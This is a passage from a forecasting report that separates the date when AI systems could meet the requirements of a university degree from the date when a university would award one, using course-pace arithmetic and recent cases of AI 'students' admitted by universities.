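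"Anyone" presumably still means a person whose identity the university can check. An AI system could enroll under its own name only if the university made an exception, which improving the model would not guarantee.

These obstacles also make a date hard to forecast from trends. Benchmark scores rise gradually and are recorded, but an exception for an AI student would depend on a few people at one institution. It might never happen, or it could happen next year if a university wanted the publicity.

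### The date of capability and the date of award

Two dates are therefore worth forecasting separately. The capability date is when an AI system could first meet the academic requirements if a university let it try. The award date is when a university confers a degree on one. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* all discuss capability. Robbins says that AI can "already" earn a degree, but in her story Claude graduates two or three years later, because even a very fast student has to enrol and take the courses.

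At Robbins's pace of eight courses a semester, Claude would finish 40 courses in five semesters, or two and a half years. At the usual five courses, it would need eight semesters. An AI system admitted in autumn 2027 would therefore finish in December 2029 at Robbins's pace and in spring 2031 at the usual pace. Robbins thinks Claude could easily take all 40 courses in one year, but a university would have to allow it.

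The example forecast at the start of this report was that an accredited US university will confer a bachelor's degree on an openly enrolled AI system before 1 January 2030. A student at the usual pace would have had to start by spring 2026 to finish in time, and no AI system is known to have enrolled openly in an ordinary US bachelor's programme by then. The forecast can now come true only if a university soon admits an AI system and either lets it study faster than usual or gives it credit for earlier work. The forecast should therefore get a low probability, even if AI can already do all the written work.

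The capability date is harder to observe. A model may be able to pass a whole programme months before anyone tests it, just as Google had been building Minerva before its MATH score appeared. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be "feasible", which is closer to capability but requires someone to judge what a laboratory could have done, and people who judge generously will choose an earlier date. The only firm evidence is a published passing result, which shows that the capability date was no later than the test.

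AI systems probably either can already pass the written work of a full degree in a subject such as computer science or mathematics, or will be able to soon. The strong results on new exams and MIT's judgement both support this, but nobody has tested a full programme, so an untried course might still be too hard. For a programme with compulsory labs, the date depends on robots and could be many years later.

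### AI "students" on university rolls

Several universities have announced AI students, which could make both dates harder to determine. In 2021 Tsinghua University in Beijing presented a virtual student, Hua Zhibing. In 2025 news outlets reported that the University of Applied Arts Vienna had admitted Flynn, an AI system built by two students, to its digital art programme. The same year, the Shanghai Theatre Academy accepted a humanoid robot, Xueba 01, as a doctoral student in drama.

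These enrolments show that a university will sometimes admit an AI system, which weakens the claim that admission rules make it impossible. But they are closer to BINA48's semester in a philosophy class than to a test. They are artistic or research projects in which people build the system and help it take part, and a university that admits one for those reasons has little reason to fail it. An enrolment is evidence of capability only if the system's grades are published and its work is marked to the same standard as other students' work.

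An honorary degree would show even less, since the recipient takes no courses. A doctorate for the robot in Shanghai would be a harder case because a real university would award it at the end of a real programme. A question based only on whether "an AI has received a degree" would then have to resolve as "yes". To avoid that, the resolution criteria should require the university to publish the system's marks and list the help it received.
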